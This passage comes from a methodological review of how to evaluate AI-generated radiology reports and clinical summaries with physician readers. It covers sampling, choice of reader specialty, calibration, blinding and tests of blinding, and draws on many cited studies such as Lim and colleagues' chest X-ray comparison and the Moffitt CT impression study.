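AIRead found more of everything in this table but also raised more false alarms. For effusions this looks like a good trade-off, with 51 more found and 15 more false alarms. For nodules, it found 18 more but raised 35 more false alarms, each of which might lead to a needless CT. The readers' grades favor AIRead so strongly partly because a reader with only the X-ray often can't tell that a faint "nodule" is nothing. The table may also undercount what the radiologists saw, because they wrote very short reports. Some may have noticed an enlarged heart but not thought it worth mentioning,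 and the software would count that as a miss.

The 13.9 percent is an uncertain measure of radiologists in general. During the last 14 months of the study period, a national strike of junior doctors left the board-certified radiologists to cover the emergency department on top of their usual work. The board-certified radiologists' reports had a rate of 15.8 percent, against 13.3 percent for the residents' reports. The models received only the X-ray, but Lim and colleagues acknowledge that some radiologists may have already had the CT available when they finalized their reports, which would have made the radiologists look better.

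At least one author is affiliated with Soombit.ai, the company that makes the winning model, and the three readers are also authors. Blinding limits how much these interests can affect the grades, but the interests can still affect earlier choices, such as which competing models to include and how to prompt them. An independent group should repeat the comparison before a hospital relies on it.

### Why human-written reports need grades too

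If Lim and colleagues had graded only the AI reports, MedGemma's rate of unacceptable misses, 16.8 percent or about one evaluation in six, would look alarming. Next to the radiologists' 13.9 percent, it looks slightly worse than current practice. If the original reports had been the reference standard, AIRead could not have scored better than the radiologists.

The human baseline also differs between hospitals and readers. In another chest X-ray study, summarized by Huang and colleagues, readers accepted 73.3 percent of radiologists' reports and 70.5 percent of AI reports. An AI acceptance rate of 74 percent would beat the radiologists in one of the two studies but fall just short in the other. Researchers therefore need to have their own radiologists' reports graded rather than rely on a figure from another study.

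For a fair comparison, the readers need the information that the human author relied on. Radiologists routinely write, for example, that an effusion is larger than on the previous X-ray. Tanno and colleagues' readers did not have the previous X-ray, and the category "incorrect finding" included such statements. Lim and colleagues excluded 19 patients whose reports contained comparisons, and Bai and colleagues enrolled only patients without earlier chest X-rays. Exclusion makes the comparison fairer but leaves out follow-up, which is a large part of a radiologist's work. Giving the earlier images to both the readers and the AI system would solve the problem without leaving out follow-up.

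### Consecutive, enriched and corrupted cases

A consecutive sample contains every eligible patient from a certain period. It is the only one of the three that gives realistic error rates directly, but it is inefficient for studying rare, dangerous errors. If 1 report in 100 contains a dangerous error, 300 consecutive reports will contain about three, too few to compare two systems. Eligibility rules can also make a consecutive sample differ from typical patients. Lim and colleagues needed a CT for every patient, and doctors tend to order one when a patient is very ill or the X-ray is unclear. Two thirds of the X-rays in their sample were abnormal according to the original reports.

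In an enriched sample, researchers deliberately include more patients with disease than a random sample would contain. Harrabi and colleagues required that at least 10 percent of their 288 angiograms show a blood clot. In the full test set, clots affected 217 artery segments across 4,828 angiograms, so at most 4.5 percent of angiograms had one. The sample contains more difficult cases than routine practice does, so both kinds of report could be more usable in routine practice.

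Researchers can correct for enrichment if they report results for each group of patients. Tanno and colleagues' readers found 0.12 errors per AI report on abnormal Indian X-rays and 0.04 on normal ones. Abnormal X-rays made up 80 percent of the Indian sample, so the average was 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.04, or about 0.10. In a clinic where only 30 percent are abnormal, the average would be 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.04, or about 0.06. The original reports had 0.15 errors on abnormal X-rays and 0.09 on normal ones, so their average would fall from about 0.14 to 0.11. This correction works only if the cases within each group are typical of that group.

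Artificially corrupted texts, such as most of those in MedVAL-Bench, can show how often physicians overlook errors, because the researchers know where at least one error is. If readers catch only 80 of 100 planted omissions, they may have missed some in the ordinary reports too, even if they counted few there. Corrupted texts can't show how often a system fails. They belong in a separate analysis because mixing them into the main results would make the system look worse than it is.

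### Reports that never reach the reader

AI systems sometimes return nothing, stop mid-sentence or refuse the task. If researchers discard these outputs, they overstate the system's performance. Suppose a system receives 1,000 X-rays and completes 950 reports, of which readers accept 760. The acceptance rate is 80 percent if researchers count only the completed reports, but 76 percent if they count every X-ray. Unusual images seem more likely to cause failures, so the discarded cases are probably harder than average. A system that fails on its hardest cases could then score higher than one that attempts them all.

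Lim and colleagues appear to have kept every generated report, since each model has the full 1,434 grades on the main outcome even though MedGemma's reports sometimes contained incomplete sentences. This is unusual. Huang and colleagues examined how 68 technical studies dealt with failed generations, and judged 66 to be at high risk of bias on this point and the other two at serious risk. They used their own assessment tool, which had not been formally validated, so the exact ratings depend on their standards.

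### What to settle before the first reading

Teams make these choices so differently that Huang and colleagues, in the same review, could not pool any outcome from their 101 studies. No two studies had a comparable task, definition and data structure. Only 21 had results from human evaluation or clinical use that the reviewers considered interpretable. Of these, six measured expert acceptance, six measured safety errors and two measured blinded preference. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for all of these outcomes. They excluded preprints, so the newest systems may be missing, but adding those systems would not make the definitions in the older studies compatible.

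A protocol should therefore fix the following points before any reader opens a report:

- The design and one main outcome, including its cut-off. When Lim and colleagues counted only reports that were usable without any edits, AIRead fell from 84.5 to 58.2 percent and the radiologists from 74.3 to 43.5 percent. Bai and colleagues named four primary outcomes, which gives a study four chances of success.
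- The version of the AI system, its prompt and its thresholds.
- The information that the AI system, the human author and the readers each receive, including earlier images.
- The reference standard, who establishes it and when. Lim and colleagues left the CT review until after the grading, so it could not influence the grades.
- The rules for choosing and excluding cases and, for an enriched sample, the share of each group in ordinary practice.
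- The unit of analysis. The 1,434 grades per model in Seoul came from 478 patients and three readers, and a calculation that treats them as 1,434 independent patients will overstate the precision.
- The rule for combining several readers' judgments and for counting ties.
- The treatment of failed generations and unanswered questions. Harrabi and colleagues counted a blank answer about missed findings or hallucinations as "no problem". For the question whether the report had identified the most important lesion, they left blanks out, and the percentages imply that readers had answered it in fewer than half of the evaluations.
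- The number of cases and readers, with the calculation behind it. Bai and colleagues based theirs on a pilot experiment.

Several reporting guidelines cover parts of this list. CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, was updated in 2024 and fits most radiology studies. TRIPOD+AI, also from 2024, is for models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, and Harrabi and colleagues followed it. For clinical trials of AI systems, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol and CONSORT-AI the final report, and Bai and colleagues used both. None of the four specifically covers physicians grading free text, so a team that completes the right checklist may still have to add its rules for ties, blank answers and failed generations. Bai and colleagues also registered their trial publicly. Registering a trial before the first patient enrolls lets outsiders compare the planned outcomes with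 the published ones.

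## Choosing readers among radiologists, internists and other physicians

A protocol also has to say who the readers are. MedVAL-Bench assigned its radiology texts to radiology readers and its visit notes to internists, but the type of text does not always determine which specialty should grade it. A radiologist writes the impression on a cancer CT for an oncologist to act on, and either could reasonably grade an AI-written version.

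### What each specialty can check

Radiologists are the natural choice for judging whether a report matches the image. Suppose an AI system reports "no pneumothorax" on an X-ray that shows a thin rim of air at the top of one lung. A radiologist would probably see the rim, but an internist could easily overlook it and accept the report. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (Huang, Neill and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which trainees' accuracy on conditions such as pneumothorax was as low as 9 percent. It also cites a finding that emergency physicians and radiologists differ in a clinically significant way on only 1 to 2 percent of chest X-rays. Both figures can be true because most routine X-rays contain nothing so subtle.

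Internists are better suited than radiologists to checking summaries of patient records. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, one summary gave the final plan as following up laboratory tests and psychiatric recommendations, but that was the plan at shift handover. The doctors later judged the patient safe to go home. A radiologist checking the summary might find the handover plan in the record and look no further. A physician who writes such notes knows that a handover plan is provisional and looks for a later entry. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* describes similar errors about drugs. The model several times reported a drug as given when the referring doctor had said only that it was under consideration or ready.

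Treating physicians can also judge whether a report supports the next decision. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a scale on which a radiologist judged whether a report "would result in correct patient management". A radiologist can tell whether the important findings are there, but other doctors usually choose the treatment. *Imaging-Based Disease Assessment and Management Recommendations* compared radiology reports with the conclusions of sarcoma tumor boards, meetings where several specialties plan a cancer patient's care. The reports and the boards differed on the state of the disease 17.7 percent of the time and on what to do next 64 percent of the time. This suggests that a radiologist's opinion on management is a weak substitute for the treating physician's, although the figures are not error rates for radiologists, since the boards presumably knew more about the patients.

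In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether any physician can find errors that are visible in the text alone. They used 200 reports, half of which contained errors that radiologists had made in routine work, and excluded errors that could only be verified on the image. Each group had two readers.

| Readers | Errors found | False alarms |
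|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% |
| Other physicians | 66% | 13% |
| Nonphysicians | 38% | 17% |

The other physicians found wrong locations as often as the junior radiologists did (88 percent), but they found only 59 percent of errors of meaning, compared with 74 to 83 percent for the radiologists. Radiologists had decided which passages counted as errors, so the test may have favored readers with the same habits. Even so, readers like these physicians would raise false alarms on about one correct report in eight, making an AI system look worse than it is.

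### Three versions of 200 cancer CT impressions

Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of specialties in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*. They took 200 CT reports from the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, 50 by each of four abdominal radiologists, and obtained three impressions for each report: the radiologist's original, one from a custom model made by the company Rad AI, and one from GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model given a detailed prompt. Rad AI had trained its model on two to five years of earlier reports by the same radiologists. Both models received the findings, the reason for the scan and the scanning protocol.

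Ten physicians graded the impressions without being told the source. The four original radiologists each graded their own 50 cases, at least six months after the newest report. Three other abdominal radiologists and three oncologists graded 80 cases each, so each of these two groups covered all 200 cases and graded 40 of them twice. For every case, the reader chose one preferred impression. Phadke and colleagues published the differences between the versions' shares of these choices, and the shares themselves follow from the differences:

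| Readers | Choices | Original | Custom model | Generic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists | 200 | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Independent radiologists | 240 | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists | 240 | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

Both groups of radiologists strongly preferred the original and custom impressions to the generic ones. The oncologists had no statistically significant preference.

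The radiologists seem to have disliked the generic impressions for their length rather than errors. The generic impressions averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the originals and 34 for the custom model's. Radiologists rated them 1.3 to 1.4 for conciseness on a three-point scale, compared with 2.7 to 2.8 for the other versions. Correctness scores were nearly identical for all three versions, and the generic impressions scored slightly higher for completeness. The oncologists found the generic impressions slightly clearer (2.92, compared with 2.79 for the originals and 2.76 for the custom model's) but no more useful.

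Oncologists may well welcome details that radiologists consider clutter, but part of the gap could also come from the different forms the two specialties filled in. Only radiologists scored conciseness, and only oncologists scored clarity and usefulness. A reader who has just marked an impression down for its length may be less likely to choose it. The oncologists' even split could mean that they didn't mind which version they received, or that the three of them had opposite preferences that canceled out.

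Rad AI paid for the study. Five authors, including the first, are or were its employees, and two more have contracts with it. Everyone who helped design the study or ran the statistics was affiliated with Rad AI, and the first author drafted the manuscript. Phadke and colleagues nevertheless declare that the funder had no role in interpreting the data or preparing the manuscript, which is hard to reconcile with these roles. They also don't name the readers, so outsiders can't tell whether the two contractors were among the "independent" radiologists.

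These interests matter most for the comparison between the two models, since people with ties to Rad AI chose the competitor and its prompt. They are less likely to explain the difference between radiologists and oncologists, who judged the same texts. Rad AI blurred that difference in its press release, *First Peer-Reviewed Study to Evaluate AI-Generated Impressions Demonstrates Radiologist Preference* (2026), by stating that general-purpose models "fall short in usability and clarity". Only the oncologists had scored clarity, and they gave the general-purpose model the highest score.

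### Earlier studies with treating physicians

Radiologists and referring physicians (doctors who order such examinations) had already disagreed about an older model, GPT-4. In *Evaluating GPT-4 on Impressions Generation in Radiology Reports*, Sun, Ong and colleagues (2023) had it write an impression for each of 50 chest X-ray reports. Three radiologists rated the human-written impressions as more coherent, more comprehensive, more factually consistent and less harmful than GPT-4's. Two referring physicians found GPT-4's impressions more coherent and less harmful.

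Greater length probably doesn't explain this result, because the prompt asked GPT-4 for a single short line. The radiologists complained of unsupported statements, missing information and false certainty. The referring physicians may have overlooked some of these faults, or the radiologists may have been too strict about harmless ones. With only two referring physicians, the result could also reflect personal taste.

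Huang, Neill and colleagues used only treating physicians as readers. Six emergency physicians, all co-authors, graded reports on 500 emergency chest X-rays. The reports came from a radiologist, an AI system and a teleradiology service, which reads images remotely overnight. The physicians could see the current and previous X-rays. Two physicians graded each report, and a grade below 3 out of 5 meant an error would change how they treated the patient.

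They gave such grades in 51 of 1,000 evaluations of the radiologists' reports, 76 for the AI system and 72 for the teleradiology service. The differences were not statistically significant. On the full five-point scale, the AI and radiologist reports scored about the same, and the teleradiology reports scored lower. Some of the teleradiology reports were very terse, and one was just the word "normal", so the lower scores may reflect style more than accuracy.

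Emergency physicians were a sensible choice for judging whether a report would help in an emergency department, but a weaker one for checking the diagnosis. Huang, Neill and colleagues called for an evaluation by radiologists before use in general radiology.

Treating physicians do not always view AI text more favorably than radiologists do. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, Zanardo, Albano and colleagues (2026) compared 104 lumbar spine MRI reports by radiologists with 21 by ChatGPT-4o. A general practitioner and an orthopedic surgeon both found the radiologists' reports easier to understand, with median scores of 4 and 5 out of 5 against 3 for the AI reports. One radiologist and two radiology residents also preferred the human reports. These three graded the findings and conclusions without seeing the images, so they could judge whether a report was detailed and coherent but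 could not check it against the images, which is the main reason to recruit radiologists.

### Seniority and subspecialty

Residents are usually easier to recruit than senior physicians, and junior readers may be good enough for some tasks. In the Chinese study, junior radiologists found about as many errors as senior ones, but those errors were visible in the text. Judging whether a conclusion follows from the findings may take more experience.

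In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (Verdone, Cardall and colleagues, 2025), four board-certified breast radiologists and four residents, three of them first-years, checked 100 report drafts written by residents for three kinds of error. The radiologists agreed with one another more than the residents did on all three. The gap was largest on whether the draft's cancer-risk category matched its own description (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65 for the radiologists and 0.52 for the residents). The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is only suggestive. Senior readers may also agree because they share a mistaken habit.

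Subspecialists know one part of the body in more detail. *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* had five cardiothoracic radiologists evaluate chest CT impressions to test the model more strictly. In *Comparative analysis of GPT-4-based ChatGPT's diagnostic performance with radiologists*, neuroradiologists agreed slightly more with one another about brain tumors than with general radiologists. Subspecialists are a good choice for testing a claim that an AI system matches expert reporting, but they may also find fault with reports by general radiologists at a small hospital.

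A single reader, however senior, cannot represent a specialty. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, each case had one reviewer. The reviewers' strictness varied with a standard deviation of 0.65 to 0.80, which is larger than the estimated difference of 0.43 in completeness between AI-written and physician-written summaries. If the strictest reviewer had graded most of one group's summaries, that alone could have produced a difference of this size.

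### Independence from the developer and the author

A reader who helped build the system may want it to succeed and may recognize its writing. *Lingshu* (2025) reports that its two radiologists, with 12 and 7 years of experience after residency, took no part in developing the model. Zanardo and colleagues were less careful, using a board-certified reader who had helped write the clinical scenarios from which ChatGPT produced its reports. He could have recognized a scenario even though nobody told him which reports came from the AI.

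Readers should also not have written any of the texts they evaluate. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), two radiologists who had written none of the original reports checked the system's work on 45 of them, with the authors' names removed. In the Moffitt study, the original radiologists chose their own impressions over the custom model's by 9 percentage points, while independent radiologists were about evenly divided. The original radiologists also rated their own impressions as significantly more complete, but the independent radiologists did not find a significant difference.

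The difference between the two groups' choices looks like a preference for one's own work, but it is small enough to be due to chance. The original radiologists were also comparing their own writing with drafts from a model trained to imitate it. They are useful for judging whether a radiologist would be willing to sign the draft, but other readers are needed to judge whether it is as good as the original.

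### Whether to train the readers

Readers often interpret the same scale differently. In a calibration session, they grade a few practice texts, compare their grades and agree on what each point on the scale means. The usual argument for calibration is that it raises agreement, so that differences in the final grades reflect the texts rather than misunderstandings about the form. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a study of mental-health conversations, trained and calibrated six clinicians, then recalculated their agreement after every 30 conversations to catch drift, and gave them feedback.

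Phadke and colleagues deliberately left out training and calibration so they could record the views of different kinds of clinicians and avoid "instruction bias". Their main result supports that choice. If a trainer had taught all ten readers that a good impression is short, the oncologists might have marked down the generic impressions too, and the difference between the specialties would have disappeared.

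Disagreement among the independent radiologists is harder to interpret without a calibration session. Their agreement on correctness was close to chance, and it is unclear whether they disagreed about the impressions or about what "correct" meant.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement for two groups of physicians, but the figures can't show how much practice with a quality standard helped. Three attending physicians applied the standard to hospital courses while it was being developed, with good reliability (coefficients of 0.76 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect). The main study recruited eight hospitalists, internists who treat hospital patients, who had never used the standard. Each read a patient's record for ten minutes and then compared two hospital courses. Pairs of hospitalists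 gave identical grades only 26 to 47 percent of the time. However, they were comparing two texts on a five-point scale, while the attending physicians had answered yes-or-no questions about single texts, and the attending physicians' coefficients describe the average of three readers.

A reasonable compromise is to train readers on definitions and leave their clinical judgment alone. They can practice telling an omission from a sensible abridgement, or learn where the record lists the drugs a patient actually received. Trainers should not tell them how long a good impression is or how much risk to tolerate. Researchers who want both overall preferences and error grades can collect the preferences before the training and the grades after it.

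### Matching readers to the claim

The choice becomes easier once the researchers have written down the claim that they want to test.

| Claim | Readers | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The report describes the image correctly | Radiologists, with subspecialists for difficult examinations | The image and any earlier ones |
| The impression is faithful to the findings | Radiologists | The findings |
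| The hospital course or visit note is accurate | Internists or others who write such texts | The full record or conversation |
| The report supports the next decision | Physicians who order such examinations | The report and the patient's clinical situation |
| Patients can understand the text | Patients, with physicians to check its accuracy | The text, and the source text for the physicians |

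The same physicians can favor different reports depending on the question they are asked. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, physicians preferred the radiologist's report in 74 percent of evaluations but considered the AI version better suited to patients in 81 percent. Overall preference would have been the wrong measure for software meant to help patients.

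Two specialties should grade the same text when one normally writes it, the other acts on it, and the study makes claims about both its accuracy and its usefulness. A hospital that wants AI-written impressions for cancer CTs needs radiologists to check them against the scans and oncologists to say whether they could use them to plan treatment. Both groups should answer at least one identical question, in the same place on the form. Otherwise, a difference between their answers could come from the wording or placement of the questions.

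A study with readers from more than one specialty should report each specialty's grades separately. If Phadke and colleagues had pooled all 680 choices, the generic model would have won 18 percent, which describes neither the radiologists (9 percent) nor the oncologists (34 percent). The pooled figure also depends on how many choices each group made. The radiologists made 440 and the oncologists 240. If those numbers had been reversed and the preferences had stayed the same, the generic model would have won 25 percent.

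Averaging readers' grades can also hide a dangerous error in a single text. An oncologist might give an impression the top grade for clarity and usefulness while a radiologist gives it the bottom grade because it misstates the scan findings. The average would make the impression look mediocre, even though the oncologist was ready to act on the error.

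## Blinding the readers and checking that it worked

Readers may grade a text differently if they think an AI system wrote it. Blinding is meant to prevent this by hiding the author, but it often fails because the writing style reveals the author. A study therefore also needs to test whether its blinding worked.

### How much an authorship label matters

Researchers can measure the effect of a label by showing people the same text attributed to different sources. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with written findings and a proposed diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some physicians read that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, while the others read that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson.

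The 138 radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points higher on a seven-point scale when it carried Dr. Johnson's name. They rated wrong advice about one point lower than correct advice, so the label mattered roughly half as much as correctness did. Among the 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians, the label made a difference of only 0.22 points, which was not statistically significant. These figures may overstate how much the label affected judgments of the text, because two of the four questions behind the rating were about trusting the source and consulting it again.

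The effect also did not reappear in a follow-up with 222 physicians, all of whom received correct advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) found that the label changed the average rating by 0.04 points or less in both groups. The abstract states that physicians rated AI advice higher, but the detailed results don't support this.

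Members of the public also seem to rate advice lower when they believe it comes from AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed identical answers to 2,280 people. In the first of two experiments, people rated the answers about 0.28 standard deviations more reliable under a physician's name than under an AI label. Adding that a physician had worked with the AI did not raise the ratings. The label had no effect on how easy people found the answers to understand, so questions about trust may need blinding more than questions about clarity. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice from a nurse more credible than advice from AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more.

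### Hiding the author

Researchers start by removing names, hospital headers and phrases that reveal who or what wrote the text. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) deleted sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence" from ChatGPT's answers to doctors' questions about drugs. For their lumbar spine study, Zanardo and colleagues had ChatGPT follow the hospital's report template. They also chose readers who had never worked at that hospital, so that they would be less likely to recognize a colleague's habits.

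A computer should then randomize the order of the cases and of the reports within each case. In a side-by-side comparison, the AI report should appear on the left about half the time, in case readers favor one side. The computer should also reassign labels such as "A" and "B" at random for every case, because if "A" always meant the AI system, one revealing sentence would unblind the whole study.

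Readers should not know how many texts the AI system wrote. A reader who knows that 21 of 125 reports are AI-written and thinks they have found all 21 can assume a human wrote the rest. A side-by-side comparison of one AI report with one human report can't hide the ratio, so recognizing either report identifies the other.

Readers' knowledge of the study's purpose also matters. Zanardo and colleagues' readers knew that the set contained AI reports, which the researchers list as a possible source of bias. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, participants learned only that the study compared different types of written responses, which gives readers less reason to look for signs of AI writing.

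Finally, readers should work separately and have no access to one another's grades. Otherwise, a reader who notices that one system always ends with the same sentence could unblind the others.

### When readers need a gap between readings

When a reader sees the same case twice and memory of the first reading could influence the second, the readings need to be separated by a gap. In an assisted reading study, a radiologist who has read about a nodule in an AI draft may look for it when reading the X-ray again without the draft. A month's gap, as in many device trials, makes this less likely but does not remove the effect of practice, so the order of the two readings should still vary between readers. A gap also helps when radiologists grade their own old reports, as some did for Phadke and colleagues, although they may still recognize their phrasing.

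Readers don't need a gap if they see each case only once, or if the study directly compares several reports on the same image. Lim and colleagues had their readers grade all six reports on an X-ray in one session. This saved time and let each reader judge every report against the same understanding of the image.

But reading one report could also affect how a reader grades the next. If a report mentions a faint pleural effusion that the reader had overlooked, the reader may check the image, see it and mark down the next report for omitting it. Random order spreads this effect across the six sources, so the comparison stays fair, but readers may find more misses than they would with one report per case.

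### How style reveals the author

Lim and colleagues hid the sources of the reports, but the reports looked very different:

| Source | Median length in words | Range of the middle half | Language rated good or excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 | 4–7 | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 10 | 4–15 | 82.9% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 14–28 | 78.4% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 27–38 | 88.0% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 32–66 | 88.4% |
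| MedGemma | 275 | 242–321 | 69.7% |

After a few cases, a reader would almost certainly recognize MedGemma's reports, even without knowing the model's name. One of the three readers consistently gave MedGemma's long lists lower marks for clarity. Lim and colleagues point out that Korean radiologists usually write briefly, so readers used to longer reports might have given higher marks.

A report's content could also reveal its source. The researchers had excluded original reports that made comparisons with earlier images, so any such comparison pointed to an AI system. The readers were co-authors and may well have known this. Reports by AIRead, the best-rated model, were probably the hardest to tell from the radiologists' because both were often only a few words long. This makes AIRead's lead over the radiologists more credible than if its reports had been as distinctive as MedGemma's.

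Readers can sometimes tell who wrote a summary even when the AI and the doctors write to the same length. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, asked GPT-4 and seven British primary care doctors to summarize a simulated patient record in about 100 words. The same doctors then graded summaries they had not written, and correctly identified the author 89.8 percent of the time. They rated the doctors' summaries slightly higher, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00 for GPT-4's. Because they could usually recognize the author, a mild prejudice against AI could explain a difference that small.

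These doctors had an unusual advantage because they had trained together and may have known one another's style. But the three readers in Krichevsky and colleagues' study also recognized the AI answers despite the deletions.

Text from newer models can be much harder to recognize as AI-written, depending on the prompt. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), 100 clinicians read AI-written descriptions of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. They attributed 77.8 percent of the descriptions to AI when the model received a bare prompt, but only 14.7 percent when it received the full instructions. With the full instructions, no clinician attributed the texts by GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to AI. A team therefore can't rely on an earlier study's blinding results, even if that study used the same model.

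### Whether to equalize length and format

Making the texts look alike helps keep readers blinded, but it can change the product under test. If someone cut MedGemma's 275-word report to ten words, readers would no longer be grading what a hospital would receive. The cut might remove a false finding and make the report look safer than the original, or remove a correct one and make it look worse. It would also hide the report's length, which is a drawback for an emergency department doctor who would have to read it all.

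Smaller edits carry less risk. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, removed bullet points and other signs of AI writing from GPT-4's psychological advice before comparing it with experts' newspaper columns. Removing these is reasonable if readers judge only whether the advice is sound, but less so if they also judge whether it is easy to use.

Another option is to vary the system's wording. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MRI2Rep*, describe an AI system that predicts findings from liver MRI scans and turns them into sentences with fixed templates. Readers would soon have recognized its reports by their identical sentences, so the researchers had another model write several versions of each template in the hospital's style, and the software chose among them at random.

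Whether to equalize the reports' format depends on the outcome being measured. For counting clinical errors, researchers can equalize it if someone who does not grade the reports checks that the clinical content has not changed. For acceptability and clarity, readers should see the text exactly as the software would deliver it, even if that weakens the blinding. A study that measures both can prepare two versions of each report and give them to different readers.

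### Testing the blinding

The direct way to test blinding is to ask readers who they think wrote a text and how sure they are. They should answer only after submitting their grades for it. Asking after every report encourages them to think about authorship when grading the next one, so it is safer to wait until all the grading is finished and then ask about a sample of the texts.

Li and colleagues used a weaker check. Their two radiologists graded 40 AI reports and 60 originals without knowing the ratio, and accepted 70 to 75 percent of the AI reports and 95 to 100 percent of the originals. The radiologists said they had no systematic strategy for identifying the AI reports, which Li and colleagues took as support for the blinding. But a reader can recognize a style without having a strategy. The system could describe only the general state of the liver and the type, location and number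 of lesions, so this narrow content may have revealed which reports were AI-written. Asking the radiologists to guess the source of each of the 100 reports would have shown whether they could tell.

Readers' guesses about who wrote each report are useful only when compared with chance, and the accuracy expected by chance depends on the mix of human and AI reports. Zanardo and colleagues had five readers classify 104 human and 21 AI reports. A reader who always answered "human" would have been right 83.2 percent of the time. A fairer measure averages the share of AI reports and the share of human reports that the reader identified correctly. Uninformed guessing gives about 50 percent on this measure, whatever the mix.

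| Reader | AI reports taken for human (of 21) | Human reports taken for AI (of 104) | Correct overall | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 7 | 8 | 88.0% | 79% |
| Resident 1 | 18 | 25 | 65.6% | 45% |
| Resident 2 | 7 | 0 | 94.4% | 83% |
| General practitioner | 4 | 39 | 65.6% | 72% |
| Orthopedic surgeon | 2 | 25 | 78.4% | 83% |

Four of the five readers could tell AI reports from human ones fairly well. The surgeon and the general practitioner, both nonspecialists, mistook AI reports for human ones least often, while Resident 1 did so with 18 of the 21 AI reports. These results contradict Zanardo and colleagues' conclusion that nonspecialists in particular made this mistake.

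Resident 1's grades are also the best evidence that the human reports were better. This resident could not identify the AI reports but still gave the findings and conclusions in those reports a median of 2 out of 5, compared with 5 for the radiologists' reports. Suspicion of AI can hardly explain that gap, though it may have widened the gap for the other readers.

In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists guessed whether a human or an AI wrote each of 60 research abstracts, and also rated their confidence and each abstract's quality. They correctly identified 62.4 percent of the human abstracts and 49.3 percent of the AI ones, but only 40 percent of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A study of several AI systems should therefore report the guesses for each system separately.

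### Whether grades follow the guess

Readers who recognize the author don't necessarily grade unfairly. To look for bias, researchers can sort the grades by both the actual author and the reader's guess. In this invented example, one reader grades 50 AI and 50 human reports from 1 to 7:

| Actual author | Reader's guess | Reports | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 35 | 4.2 |
| AI | Human | 15 | 4.9 |
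| Human | AI | 15 | 4.3 |
| Human | Human | 35 | 5.0 |

The reader correctly guessed whether a human or an AI wrote 70 of the 100 reports. Random guessing would get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5, so the blinding clearly failed. The human reports scored 4.79 on average and the AI reports 4.41, a gap of 0.38. But the gap was only 0.1 among reports that the reader attributed to the same kind of author. Human and AI reports alike scored 0.7 higher when the reader thought a human had written them.

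The true gap may be 0.1, with prejudice producing the rest. Or the reader may have guessed "AI" because a report was poor, in which case the low grade reflects a real fault. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

A label experiment can help estimate the bias that comes from readers guessing who wrote a report. The reader attributed 70 percent of the human reports and 30 percent of the AI reports to a human, a difference of 40 percentage points. If believing in a human author adds 0.53 points to a rating, as it did for the radiologists in *Do as AI say*, the bias is 0.4 × 0.53, or 0.21 points, more than half the rating gap. If the belief adds almost nothing, as in the follow-up, there is hardly any bias. Researchers can measure the effect for their own texts and rating form by giving a separate group of readers the same reports with randomly assigned labels.

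By the same arithmetic, grades can follow readers' guesses about the author without making a comparison unfair. In Franke Föyen and colleagues' study, 43 psychologists and psychotherapists guessed correctly 45 percent of the time, no better than chance. They rated advice 3.75 out of 5 for scientific quality when they attributed it to an expert and 2.93 when they attributed it to AI. Since their guesses had little to do with the real author, any prejudice affected both sources about equally. If they had guessed 90 percent correctly, most of that prejudice would have carried over into the comparison.

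### Recording what each reader saw

All of these checks require the researchers to know which text received which grade. For every grade, the software should store the reader's code, the case, an exact copy of the text, its position on the screen, and the time. A separate file that readers can't open should link each text to its author and, for AI texts, to the model version.

*Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a review done without such a record. Two physicians reviewed reports by a new AI system and an older one on 22 chest X-ray examinations, and found unsupported comparisons with earlier images in 9 of the new system's reports and 20 of the older system's. The researchers had to work out afterwards which system had written each report by matching the text in the physicians' notes with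 the systems' outputs. They acknowledge that they can't confirm exactly which files the physicians saw, and they call the assessment exploratory. Matching can go wrong if two systems write the same sentence about a normal X-ray, or if someone edits or regenerates a report after the review.

The physicians' notes also raise doubts about whether they worked independently. After the researchers standardized the text, the two physicians' comments on what the report had missed were identical in 21 of 22 cases for each system. Two doctors writing independently would be unlikely to use the same words that often. They may have used a list of standard phrases, worked together or copied from each other. A log of who entered what and when could have helped to show which.

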